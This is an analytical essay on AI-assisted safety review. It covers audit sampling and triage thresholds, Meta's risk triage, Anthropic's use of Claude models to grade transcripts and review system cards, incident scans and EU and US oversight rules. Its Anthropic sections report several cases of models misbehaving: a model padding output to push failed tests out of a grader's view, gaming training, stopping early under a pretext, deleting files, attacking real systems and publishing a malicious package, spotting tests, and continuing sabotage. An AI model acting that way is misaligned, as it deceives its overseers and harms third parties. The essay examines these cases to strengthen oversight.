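If a tool wrongly clears 1 per cent of cases, an audit of 300 would still find no errors about one time in 20 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Because the reviewers found none, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. When an audit finds no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a good estimate of this limit. In 9,000 cases, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 90 wrong clearances, and the audit could have missed them all. If the reviewers had found one wrong clearance among the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6 per cent, or some 140 cases. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, they would have to recheck 3,000 cases and find no errors.

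How reassuring a limit of 1 per cent is depends on how common dangerous cases were to begin with. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases were dangerous. A lottery that cleared 9,000 cases at random would let through about 90 of the dangerous ones, which is also 1 per cent of the cleared cases. The clean audit therefore only just rules out that the tool sorts no better than a lottery. The body should also compare the rate of serious faults in the cleared sample with the rate among the cases that the tool sent to people. If the tool works, the rate should be much higher among the cases sent to people.

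The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong clearance. If they catch only 70 per cent, as the infusion pump reviewer did, the limit after a clean audit of 300 rises to about 1.4 per cent. Seeding faults, as in the code review experiment, is a way to measure the share they catch. As in separate review, the auditors should not see the tool's rating. They should also examine the product itself, because rereading the questionnaire checks only the tool's reasoning, not whether the answers are true.

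Sampling is poorly suited to catching rare disasters. If one of the 9,000 cleared cases could do enormous harm, a sample of 300 has a one-in-30 chance of including it. Meta's later audit of low-risk updates can improve the rules for the next launch, but by then users already have the feature. A review body can prevent some of this exposure by drawing the sample before launch and holding those cases until someone has read them.

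### Setting the threshold

Somebody has to choose the score below which a case goes unread. Suppose a case has a probability p of containing a serious fault, a reviewer would catch that fault with probability d, and the fault would do harm worth L. If a review costs C, it is worth doing when

p × d × L > C

Suppose a review costs $2,000 and catches 70 per cent of faults. If a fault would do $1 million of harm, the review pays for itself when the chance of a fault is above one in 350. If the harm would be $100 million, the threshold falls to one in 35,000. By the rule of three, showing that the fault rate among cases the tool clears is below that threshold would take an audit of about 105,000 of them that found no faults. An audit that large is unrealistic, so the body should have a person review every case of a type that could do very great harm, whatever score the tool gives it.

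The tool can estimate p, though perhaps badly, but setting L means deciding how bad it is for a child to meet a stranger or for a million people to lose their privacy. That decision should be made by people who will have to answer for the harm and who don't depend on the launch schedule, not by the supplier or a product team whose managers reward quick launches. At Meta, one possible candidate is the board's independent privacy committee, which the chief executive does not control, according to the FTC's fact sheet. Whoever decides should write down how many wrong clearances they will accept, so that an audit can compare the actual number with that limit.

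In practice, the number of staff may determine the threshold for human review. If reviewers can read only 1,000 of 10,000 cases, the easiest policy is to clear the other 9,000 and call them low-risk. A target of 90 per cent automation can lead to the same mistake unless it is based on evidence about the cases. Job cuts then make the threshold hard to tighten, because by the time an audit shows that people should read twice as many cases, the reviewers who could have read them may have left.

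The same threshold can also select different cases after the supplier updates the tool. In the Norwegian data, the newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, going from 45.0 to 44.5 per cent. So the update made the tool better at prioritising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not those they missed, some of which may not have been visible on the scan. A body that kept the same cut-off after such an update would be using a different triage rule, and its old audit results would no longer apply.

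### Why the applicant's answers are not enough

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if the score rests on false information, and an applicant can give false answers on a questionnaire without lying. Meta launched Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, in 2017 and told parents that children could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved. According to the FTC, this was not always true. From June 2018 to July 2019, when a child on an Android phone started a group chat by selecting several contacts at once, the app did not check whether those contacts were approved to talk to one another. Some children could then chat with people their parents had not approved.

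If a triage form had asked the Messenger Kids team whether children could contact unapproved people, the team would presumably have answered no in good faith, because it had designed the app to prevent that. A tool or an auditor with only the form to read would have had no reason to doubt the answer. Someone who tried a group chat with three test accounts might have found the fault in minutes. Similarly, the maker of the infusion pump could truthfully tick a box saying it had tested the battery, even though it had done so only at room temperature.

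Incentives make the problem worse over time. Teams that file many forms learn which answers bring an instant decision and which bring a delay, and they may come to describe borderline features in whatever way gets a faster decision, without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. The FTC anticipated something similar in its 2019 settlement with Facebook. It said the independent assessor "must not rely primarily on assertions or attestations by Facebook management". The same restriction should apply to a triage tool, particularly because it can't notice when an engineer hesitates before answering.

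Meta's scanning of code partly solves this problem, because it can reveal errors in a form. But Protti also writes that the system can pre-fill key documentation. The tool may then base its rating on a draft that a similar model wrote, with the same blind spots, and that a busy team approved without correcting. Code also doesn't show who will use a product or where, which matters here as much as it did for the robot arm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, makes this criticism of Meta in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*. A location-sharing feature may have identical code in an app for delivery drivers and in one for teenagers. Where possible, the tool should therefore get information about the intended users and setting from a source other than the team's form. It should also pass the case to a person whenever the form, the code and the test results conflict.

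## How do AI developers use their models to review other models?

Meta has tens of thousands of launches to check each year, while an AI developer may have hundreds of thousands of transcripts to check before releasing a single model. These transcripts are records of what the model wrote and did in training, tests and early use. Other AI models now read far more of them than people do, run many of the tests, and help check the final report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described this work in detail, but it is describing its own reviews, and other developers may divide the work differently.

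### From test results to a decision

AI developers report their safety tests of a new model in a system card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They tested versions from different stages of training, including some without the usual safeguards, and for many of these abilities they reported the highest score from any version. The teams summarised their findings, and a separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the summary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a role named after the company's policy on catastrophic risks, then decided what level of protection the model needed.

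Anthropic also consulted outside experts, but its own employees wrote the report, criticised it and made the decision. Some of their judgements were informal. Opus 4.6's test scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model could do all the work of a junior researcher, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do it with current or near-future set-ups, though some thought it could with powerful enough supporting software.

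Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a similar process in May. Experts wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determined how the new model changed the company's latest risk assessment. A large part of the card covers alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Opus 4.7 is the previous model in the series, and Mythos Preview is a more capable one available only to selected customers. Models and people divided the alignment assessment roughly as follows.

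| Part of the review | What models did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated how worrying each summary was | Read summaries and related transcripts |
| Behavioural audit | Ran about 2,600 test sessions and scored them | Wrote most of the 1,300 or so scenarios |
| Test against Claude's written principles | Ran about 1,000 test sessions, which Opus 4.7 graded | Chose 40 areas to test |
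| Check for deliberate underperformance | Mythos Preview graded 780 transcripts | Read the five that it flagged |
| Draft of the alignment section | Mythos Preview compared it with internal discussions | Wrote the instructions and a reply |

In the behavioural audit, an investigator model receives a description of a situation, such as a user wanting help with fraud. It plays the user, makes up results when Opus 4.8 uses a tool, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the session on several dozen measures, including deception and recklessness.

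Staff could not have read this much material themselves. Anthropic reports that experts spent over a hundred hours on the alignment assessment and inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts. If they read 1,000 in 100 hours, they spent an average of six minutes on each. At that rate, reading 100,000 transcripts would take one person 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Developers use models for triage, so models select much of what people read. In one check, Mythos Preview looked for signs that a model had deliberately done badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that its developer would not add safeguards. It scored each of the 780 transcripts from 0 to 10 for these signs, and again for anything else concerning. A researcher read the five transcripts that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second. None showed clear signs of deliberate underperformance.

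Those thresholds are cautious, but Anthropic does not report that anyone read a sample of the other 775. If a researcher had read a random 100 of them and found no problems, the company could have said with 95 per cent confidence that Mythos Preview had wrongly cleared at most about 3 per cent.

A model under review can react to its reviewer. In one internal session at Anthropic, a grading model read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and sent Opus 4.8 back to work if it found failed tests. Opus 4.8 reasoned that the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large amount of clean output so that the earlier failures would fall outside the part the grader read. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught this, and the company calls such attempts very rare.

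### A model reviews the system card

Before publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic also had a model, Mythos Preview, check a near-final draft of the alignment section. The model had access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, where staff had discussed nearly all of the assessment. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out concerns that staff had. Anthropic also requested a short opinion it could publish, without commercially sensitive or hazardous details.

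Mythos Preview called the draft a "broadly accurate and candid summary" and reported no false statements. Much of its criticism concerned a habit that had worried staff during training. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy whatever was grading it, in ways that departed from the task. The review made three suggestions:

- The draft concluded that this speculation had not affected the model's outward behaviour. It should make clearer that no test looked specifically for "training-gaming", which means behaving so as to score well in training instead of doing what the task is for.
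- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. The draft should connect users' complaints about early stopping with evidence from the model's internal states, which reportedly suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut.
- The authors should confirm that one claim about late training rested on a check of the final model across the relevant types of task.

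Anthropic replied that the review was "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. Its reply lists no edits. In the published summary of findings, the conclusion about outward behaviour still appears without the qualification, although the review comes directly after the summary. The list of users' complaints mentions early stopping but not the internal evidence. On the last point, Anthropic writes that it saw no clear instances of such reasoning in the final model, but doesn't say there which types of task it checked. Readers would need to see the draft to know whether Anthropic had already changed any of these passages.

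The model's opinion had no formal weight. Anthropic calls the review an "experimental source of additional assurance", and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the risk determination.

Mythos Preview's task was to compare a report with what staff had said to one another. This comparison can reveal a concern the company plays down in public, but is much less likely to reveal one that nobody has raised. In the infusion pump case, a reviewer with this task would notice if the engineers had worried about the battery test in their messages and the summary had left it out. If none of them had thought about how the battery performs in the cold, she would probably find nothing wrong.

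There was also something like anchoring in the exercise. Mythos Preview at first found information about its review of the previous system card and wrote a very similar review. Anthropic then told it to avoid such material. A review body that gives a tool access to its past decisions could have the same problem and might not notice, since similar reviews can look reassuringly consistent.

### When a model helps to repair its own test

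Developers also use models to work on the software that runs the tests. Anthropic disclosed in February that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with harmful aims could use such access to influence its own results.

The company did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, for two reasons. It believed its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent aims of its own, and it had found no evidence of such aims in this model. The second reason is partly circular if it relies on any evaluations that the model helped to repair.

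A model can spoil a test without having harmful aims. Suppose a test of hacking ability keeps crashing, and an engineer asks the model for a fix. The model changes the software to record every crash as a failed attempt. The engineer accepts the change because crashes no longer stop the test, but the results now understate the model's hacking ability. Anthropic warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

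Some small errors survive into published results. In the weeks after Opus 4.6's release, Anthropic lowered the model's scores on two general tests of ability because a better check for cheating had found cases that the original check missed. The corrections were at most about a quarter of a percentage point and did not concern safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, reports errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not consider them a significant safety risk for that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

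### What the incident scans missed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find secret information on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to do the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

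That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR had not yet found anything itself, but staff discovered the gap because preparing records for it sent them back through the material for a different purpose.

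Anthropic then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total, to Claude for review. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 153,000 hours, or roughly 80 years of full-time work. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

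The scan found all four incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence about what else it may have missed. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The same outside partner also built the exercises that produced all four, so the scan might do worse on other kinds of incident. The second stage could not correct any mistakes the first stage made in filtering out 98 per cent of the transcripts.

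Anthropic also withdrew its first interpretation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have attacked real targets believing they were simulated. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. The company now thinks this reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let the models continue. It regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

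The new interpretation rests partly on experiments with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, from which 15 systems installed it. Researchers restarted the session in which this happened from chosen points and changed the evidence the model saw. Stronger evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

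They also showed single outputs from the session to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. This is a reason to show reviewers the raw evidence before someone else's reasoning about it. A monitoring model that reads another model's reasoning may also accept it, as Anthropic found when it ran its monitors on these transcripts.

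Anthropic now says that its pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The model's system card had described its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. When researchers later built one, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. More accurate grading of the old tests would probably not have helped much, because none of them contained this situation.

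The fourth incident was a simpler oversight. It happened in January and Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 system card in February, but the company recognised the incident only about six months after releasing the model.

### Do Claude models favour Claude?

In most of these reviews, Claude models graded other Claude models. To test for favouritism, Anthropic had its models grade transcripts of a weaker model's work, some of which included unacceptable acts such as misleading the user. It told the grader that either Claude or another AI model had produced the transcript, and compared the scores. It also varied whether the grader was told that it was Claude and whether it could reason before scoring.

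On a ten-point scale, Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any of the four versions. Opus 4.7 was more lenient when it thought the work was Claude's, by up to 0.4 points. Among earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points, and the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, according to an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, *Section 4b*.

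These effects are small, but Opus 4.7, which had the largest one in the latest test, also graded the test against Claude's written principles. That test compared only Claude models, so a general preference for Claude would have raised all the scores and probably had little effect on their order.

But the experiment measures only the effect of a name. The transcripts all came from the same weaker model, so any kind of fault the graders overlooked would be missed under either label and would not show up in the difference between the scores. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. A grader unaffected by the name Claude can therefore still approve of something that it would have done wrong itself.

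### Reviewers from one family

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but objects that the evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper argues that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

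In the behavioural audit, for example, the two investigators, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safeguards, generally agreed. Their agreement would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, but language models' errors are often correlated, even across companies. If both investigators treat deleting a few old files as ordinary tidying, they may not probe Opus 4.8 about it, and a judge from the same family may not penalise it.

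People can supply evidence that doesn't depend on those assumptions. Early users of Opus 4.8 complained that it deleted files when the need to do so was debatable. They also complained that it was overconfident, although it got near-perfect scores on Anthropic's own overconfidence test. That test, which Anthropic concedes is simple, asks for the exact command to run an unfamiliar program. Anthropic did not think the complaints seriously contradicted its overall findings, but they do show that a narrow test can miss problems that users notice.

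Human review of transcripts is a weaker safeguard when models have chosen which ones people read. The volume of material is still a good reason to use models, since most of the 9.2 million transcripts would have gone unread without Claude.

Outside evaluators address the objection more directly. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains, runs a smaller audit of the same kind on models from different developers. Meridian and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used it to audit Opus 4.8, with Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly every measure, based on the judges' average scores.

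A bias peculiar to Claude is therefore less likely to explain the good results, although one of the judges and one of the two investigators were still Claude models. Petri also uses only about a quarter as many scenarios as Anthropic's audit and has no real tools or work records. People at Meridian and AISI looked briefly through transcripts for attempts to undermine AI safety measures and found one clear and serious case, in which Opus 4.8 followed instructions from another AI system.

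AISI also ran its own tests of whether an early version of Opus 4.8 would sabotage safety research if an AI company used it as a research assistant. AISI found no spontaneous attempts. When the testers inserted the beginning of a sabotage attempt into the record, Opus 4.8 continued it 1 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview, the model that reviewed the alignment draft, did so 7 per cent of the time. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because the set-up was artificial.

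Another reason for caution was that Opus 4.8 can recognise tests. It could tell real work sessions from AISI's synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79 per cent accuracy. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its own audit, and suspects that text written by language models contains stylistic and narrative clues that are hard to remove. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results are affected whether a human or an AI grades them. Opus 4.8 found it harder to spot tests that continued real work sessions on a working computer system, so reviewers can reduce the problem by using more real material.

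METR's investigation of the four incidents starts from the original records. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and access to employees, who may share confidential information. METR can therefore look for incidents that Anthropic's scans missed, as well as judge the company's account of the four it found. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

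## Who is responsible when a tool wrote the assessment?

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer answers for risk decisions based partly on transcripts that AI models selected and graded. Reviewers in other fields also sign for work that a tool has done. Calling such a person responsible can mean that she is legally answerable for the decision, could have prevented a mistake in it, or can explain it. A reviewer who reads the whole file and writes her own report can usually explain her decision and could have prevented many of the mistakes in it. If a tool drafts the report, different people may hold these three kinds of responsibility.

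### A signed report with a gap

Suppose a tool drafts the review body's report on the infusion pump and leaves out that the company tested the battery only at room temperature. The reviewer's manager has cut the time for each case from three days to four hours. The procedure requires her to check the draft against the tool's twelve-page summary, which has the same gap. She checks every line, finds no mistakes and signs. A year later, a pump stops in a cold ambulance and a patient dies.

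| | Legally answerable? | Able to prevent the omission? | Able to explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Perhaps, to her employer | Barely, in four hours and without the file | No, she never saw the battery test |
| Manager and review body | Probably the body, for the approval | Yes, by having a person read the test reports | They can explain the procedure |
| Supplier of the tool | Depends on the contract and the country | Yes, if it knew that the tool tended to drop test conditions | Perhaps in general, but not for this file |
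| Maker of the pump | Probably, for the pump | No, but it could have tested the battery in the cold | It can explain the test, but not the draft |

Nobody can explain why the tool dropped the battery test from this file. Only the reviewer's name is on the report, although she had little power to prevent the omission. Her manager had much more power to prevent it but signed nothing.

Small changes to the story would shift the blame. If she had been given three days and the full file and never opened it, much more of the fault would be hers. If the supplier had warned that the tool often omits test conditions, and the manager had not told her, more of the fault would be the manager's.

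### The European rule on human oversight

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider of an AI system, which develops it or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stop them, and disregard or reverse what they produce.

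They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as nearly all safety review tools do.

The power to reverse an output would not have helped the pump reviewer. She could have struck out any sentence in the draft, but the draft didn't mention the battery test. Awareness of the bias might not have helped much either, since teaching Skitka's students about it did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

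Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it can't stop a manager from cutting a review from three days to four hours. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning exists, but could hardly prove that a reviewer had forgotten it when she signed the assessment.

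These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Systems in use before the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

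### Is a regulator's tool high-risk?

Article 14 applies to a review body's tool only if the tool counts as high-risk, and many such tools probably don't. A system can count as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. AI software that controls the pump's dose might qualify, but a tool that summarises the pump's file for a regulator would not qualify this way, because it is not part of the pump.

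The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes AI meant only to assist users or make a service more efficient.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement, and the European Commission treats the list of uses within them as exhaustive. Reviewing the safety of drugs, devices or reactors is not one of the eight areas. The critical infrastructure entry covers AI that helps to run things like the electricity supply safely, which is different from reading a licence application. The public benefits entry covers decisions about individuals, while the applicant in a safety review is usually a company.

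A passage in the Omnibus supports this reading. It discusses bias in AI systems that are not high-risk and gives the example of risk-scoring tools for "public permits or licences". But the passage explains a rule about correcting bias, so it does not settle how to classify every licensing tool. The Commission's guidelines are a draft and not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

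If this reading is right, the Act will place stricter duties on a tool that screens job applicants than on one that summarises a reactor's safety case. Review bodies would still have to follow the laws of their own fields. EU agencies, such as the European Medicines Agency, would also answer to the European Data Protection Supervisor for their use of AI, as the European Union confirmed in the Omnibus.

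Under the draft guidelines, a tool on the list can be exempt if its role is minor, but having a person approve its output does not by itself lower its class. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful". A tool that points an official to the relevant rules may count as preparatory, but one that evaluates the case or recommends an outcome does not. By that reasoning, a case summary might not count as preparatory, because leaving out the battery test amounts to labelling the test less useful.

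The draft also allows an exemption for a tool that flags errors in a person's finished work, provided it doesn't replace that work with a substantially different answer. The draft is therefore less strict about some tools used after a person's assessment than about tools used before it. This makes sense, since a reviewer who has finished her own assessment depends less on the tool's.

A provider decides whether an exemption applies, but must document its reasons before the system goes on sale, and authorities can ask to see them. A review body may take on a provider's duties if it gives a general-purpose model a new, high-risk purpose. It also still has a deployer's duties when the supplier runs the software. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) summarises Commission guidelines on a different part of the Act, which define a deployer as whoever is responsible for the decision to use a system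 and for how it is used, whether or not they have technical control.

### When a score is already a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice rejected a related argument, that a score can't be a decision if somebody else makes the final choice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and gives the scores to lenders. It argued that any harm came from the lenders' independent decisions. National Law Review reports that, under the ruling, calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

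In this case a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The scoring was therefore more than an aid, even though bank staff were involved. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the practice anyway.

The judgment applies the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people when the effects are serious. It does not cover a tool that rates pumps, but it could matter to a body that scores people, for instance to decide whether a pilot is medically fit to fly.

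The reasoning still helps in judging whether a reviewer's sign-off means much. If reviewers almost always adopt the tool's draft verdict, the tool may in effect be deciding, or it may be so accurate that reviewers would rarely depart from it even if they assessed every case independently. The number of departures limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If they receive 200 draft verdicts, ten of them wrong, and depart from only four, at least six wrong verdicts get through. To draw that conclusion, the body needs an independent estimate of how many drafts are wrong.

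### American agencies and the duty to give reasons

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It requires extra safeguards, including human oversight, for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. This test also depends on how much a decision relies on the output, not only on who signs it.

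An agency might say that Elsa's summary is not a principal basis for approving a drug because a reviewer makes her own assessment. That argument is convincing if she reads the trial reports, but in the pump case the reviewer has only the summary to base her assessment on.

The NRC (2025) says its strategic plan is how it meets the memorandum's requirements, and stresses safeguards, oversight and human judgement in all its activities. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the FDA also stresses that reviewers remain responsible for directing the AI and verifying its output. In these commitments, neither agency specifies how much of the original file a person must read.

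Morgan Lewis advises drug companies to prepare for AI-generated findings from the FDA. It recommends that they supply data clear enough to trace each conclusion, explain why a mistaken finding is wrong, and note any decline in the quality of the agency's letters. Such feedback could help the FDA find weaknesses in its tools, though companies have much less reason to report a hazard that a tool missed.

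A company can also challenge an FDA decision in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can overturn an agency decision that is arbitrary. They generally assess a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, using the administrative record, which is the set of documents behind the decision. Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told BioSpace that if AI contributed at any point, it may be impossible to know how the agency reached its decision.

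Keeping the tool's output would solve part of the problem. The record might then contain the 600-page pump file, the summary and the reviewer's memo, and every reason in the memo might be sound. A judge could see that the file included the battery test but couldn't tell whether anyone at the agency had considered it. An agency can meet a duty to give reasons for its conclusion without showing that anyone looked for reasons against it.

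### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on the person nearest the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system she only partly controlled, which protects the reputations of the technology and its designers.

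One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open while a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame went to the operators, although the light had misled them. The pump reviewer is in a similar position, because she knows the file only through the tool's summary.

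The idea doesn't excuse everyone who signs. A reviewer who has three days and the full file but approves the draft unread has failed to do something she could have done. To tell the two situations apart, an investigator has to know how much time the reviewer had, what material she could open and whether anyone had told her about the tool's weaknesses.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies may even make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the person who checks it, even though that safeguard doesn't work. Responsibility then moves from the officials who chose the tool to the staff who use it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, similarly said that "too many people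 perceive human oversight as a panacea" in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows what such evidence could look like, because it tested the tool, the radiologists and the rule for dividing the scans as one system.

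People may check more carefully when their name is on the decision, though the experiments with pilots gave this only mixed support. The incentive also affects only what the signer can change. The pump reviewer might read the summary twice, but she can't give herself another two and a half days. The incentive would do more good if the manager who set the schedule were also accountable.

The other reply is that a named person gives those affected someone to challenge. This helps even if she rarely catches the tool's errors. A patients' group can ask her why she approved the pump, and she can reopen the case, whereas a supplier may refuse to discuss its software with outsiders. But the benefit depends on whether she can explain the decision. If she can only repeat the tool's draft, the group will learn little from her answer.

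Despite both replies, Green's main point holds, because they support having a named person without showing that she can correct the tool. But his argument does not rule out every tool whose errors people often miss. Radiologists miss more cancers when an AI tool fails to flag them, yet those in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI support than without it. An agency could defend such a tool with measurements of how well people and the tool perform together, but it should not then claim that human oversight makes the tool safe.

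A review body could reduce the mismatch between blame and power by requiring two signatures. The reviewer would sign for her judgement of the case, and a senior official would sign for how the review was set up, including the choice of tool, the time allowed and the parts of the file that nobody has to read. In the pump case, the second signer would have been someone who could have prevented the omission.

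The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models divides responsibility similarly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities for serious, large-scale risks: overseeing how the company manages them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The people who hold these responsibilities must also have suitable staff, money, information and computing power. By a comparable standard, a safety reviewer given four hours and no file would not have suitable resources.

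### Qualifying the tool or the workflow

Engineers decide whether they can rely on a software tool in safety work by qualifying it, which means collecting evidence that it works correctly for its intended use. Existing standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, include rules for this. Annex C of a draft international standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, covers AI-based tools.

Siddique criticises the draft for treating each output as correct or incorrect and then considering whether people can catch the incorrect ones. A hazard list can be incomplete even if every entry is accurate. Under current definitions the tool has not malfunctioned, yet its list may make the reviewer less likely to find what is missing. Siddique adds that current frameworks implicitly assume one arrangement, in which the tool writes and a person reviews.

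He therefore wants to qualify the whole workflow, including the people, the order of their work and the time they have. The pump tool could pass an accuracy test if all eight faults in its summary were real and had the right page numbers. In a workflow test, the body's own reviewers would work from the summary for four hours, and their findings would be checked against the ten faults in the file. The test would show that they could report at most eight, because the procedure gave them no way to find the other two.

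Tool qualification still has advantages. A supplier can do it once for many customers, and it should catch a tool that confuses units before anyone organises a trial with busy reviewers. A workflow test applies to one body's staff, cases and schedule, and the body has to repeat it when these change. Siddique also overstates his case when he writes that a tool's effect depends "entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is". In his own formula for tool-first review, the result depends heavily on the share of hazards the tool finds. A review body needs evidence about both the tool's capability and how it is used. The standard is still a committee draft and could change to address the criticism.

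### Three questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives a finished hazard table can't tell how the team produced it. One engineer may have thought through the whole design and used AI only for the formatting. Another may have accepted the tool's list with a few edits, and the two tables may be identical. Siddique suggests that assessors ask three questions:

1. Which arrangement did the team use for each part of the analysis?
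2. If the tool went first, what evidence shows that it finds enough hazards on comparable work?
3. Where did each safety claim come from?

The second question is the hardest to answer because Siddique's threshold depends on values that nobody has measured in safety engineering. An assessor can still ask for the tool's results on similar files. If the tool has none, the team should have to justify starting from its list.

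The third question is which entries came from the tool and which came from people, which Siddique calls "epistemic provenance". If most entries came from the tool and people only edited them, the analysis is probably not much more complete than the tool's list, however experienced the people who signed it. The same question applies to the applicant's file, since a regulator's tool may miss the same things as the model that drafted the file.

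Answering these questions requires a record of where each finding came from and how someone checked it. Part of a good record for the pump might look like this.

| Entry | Origin | Evidence a person opened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
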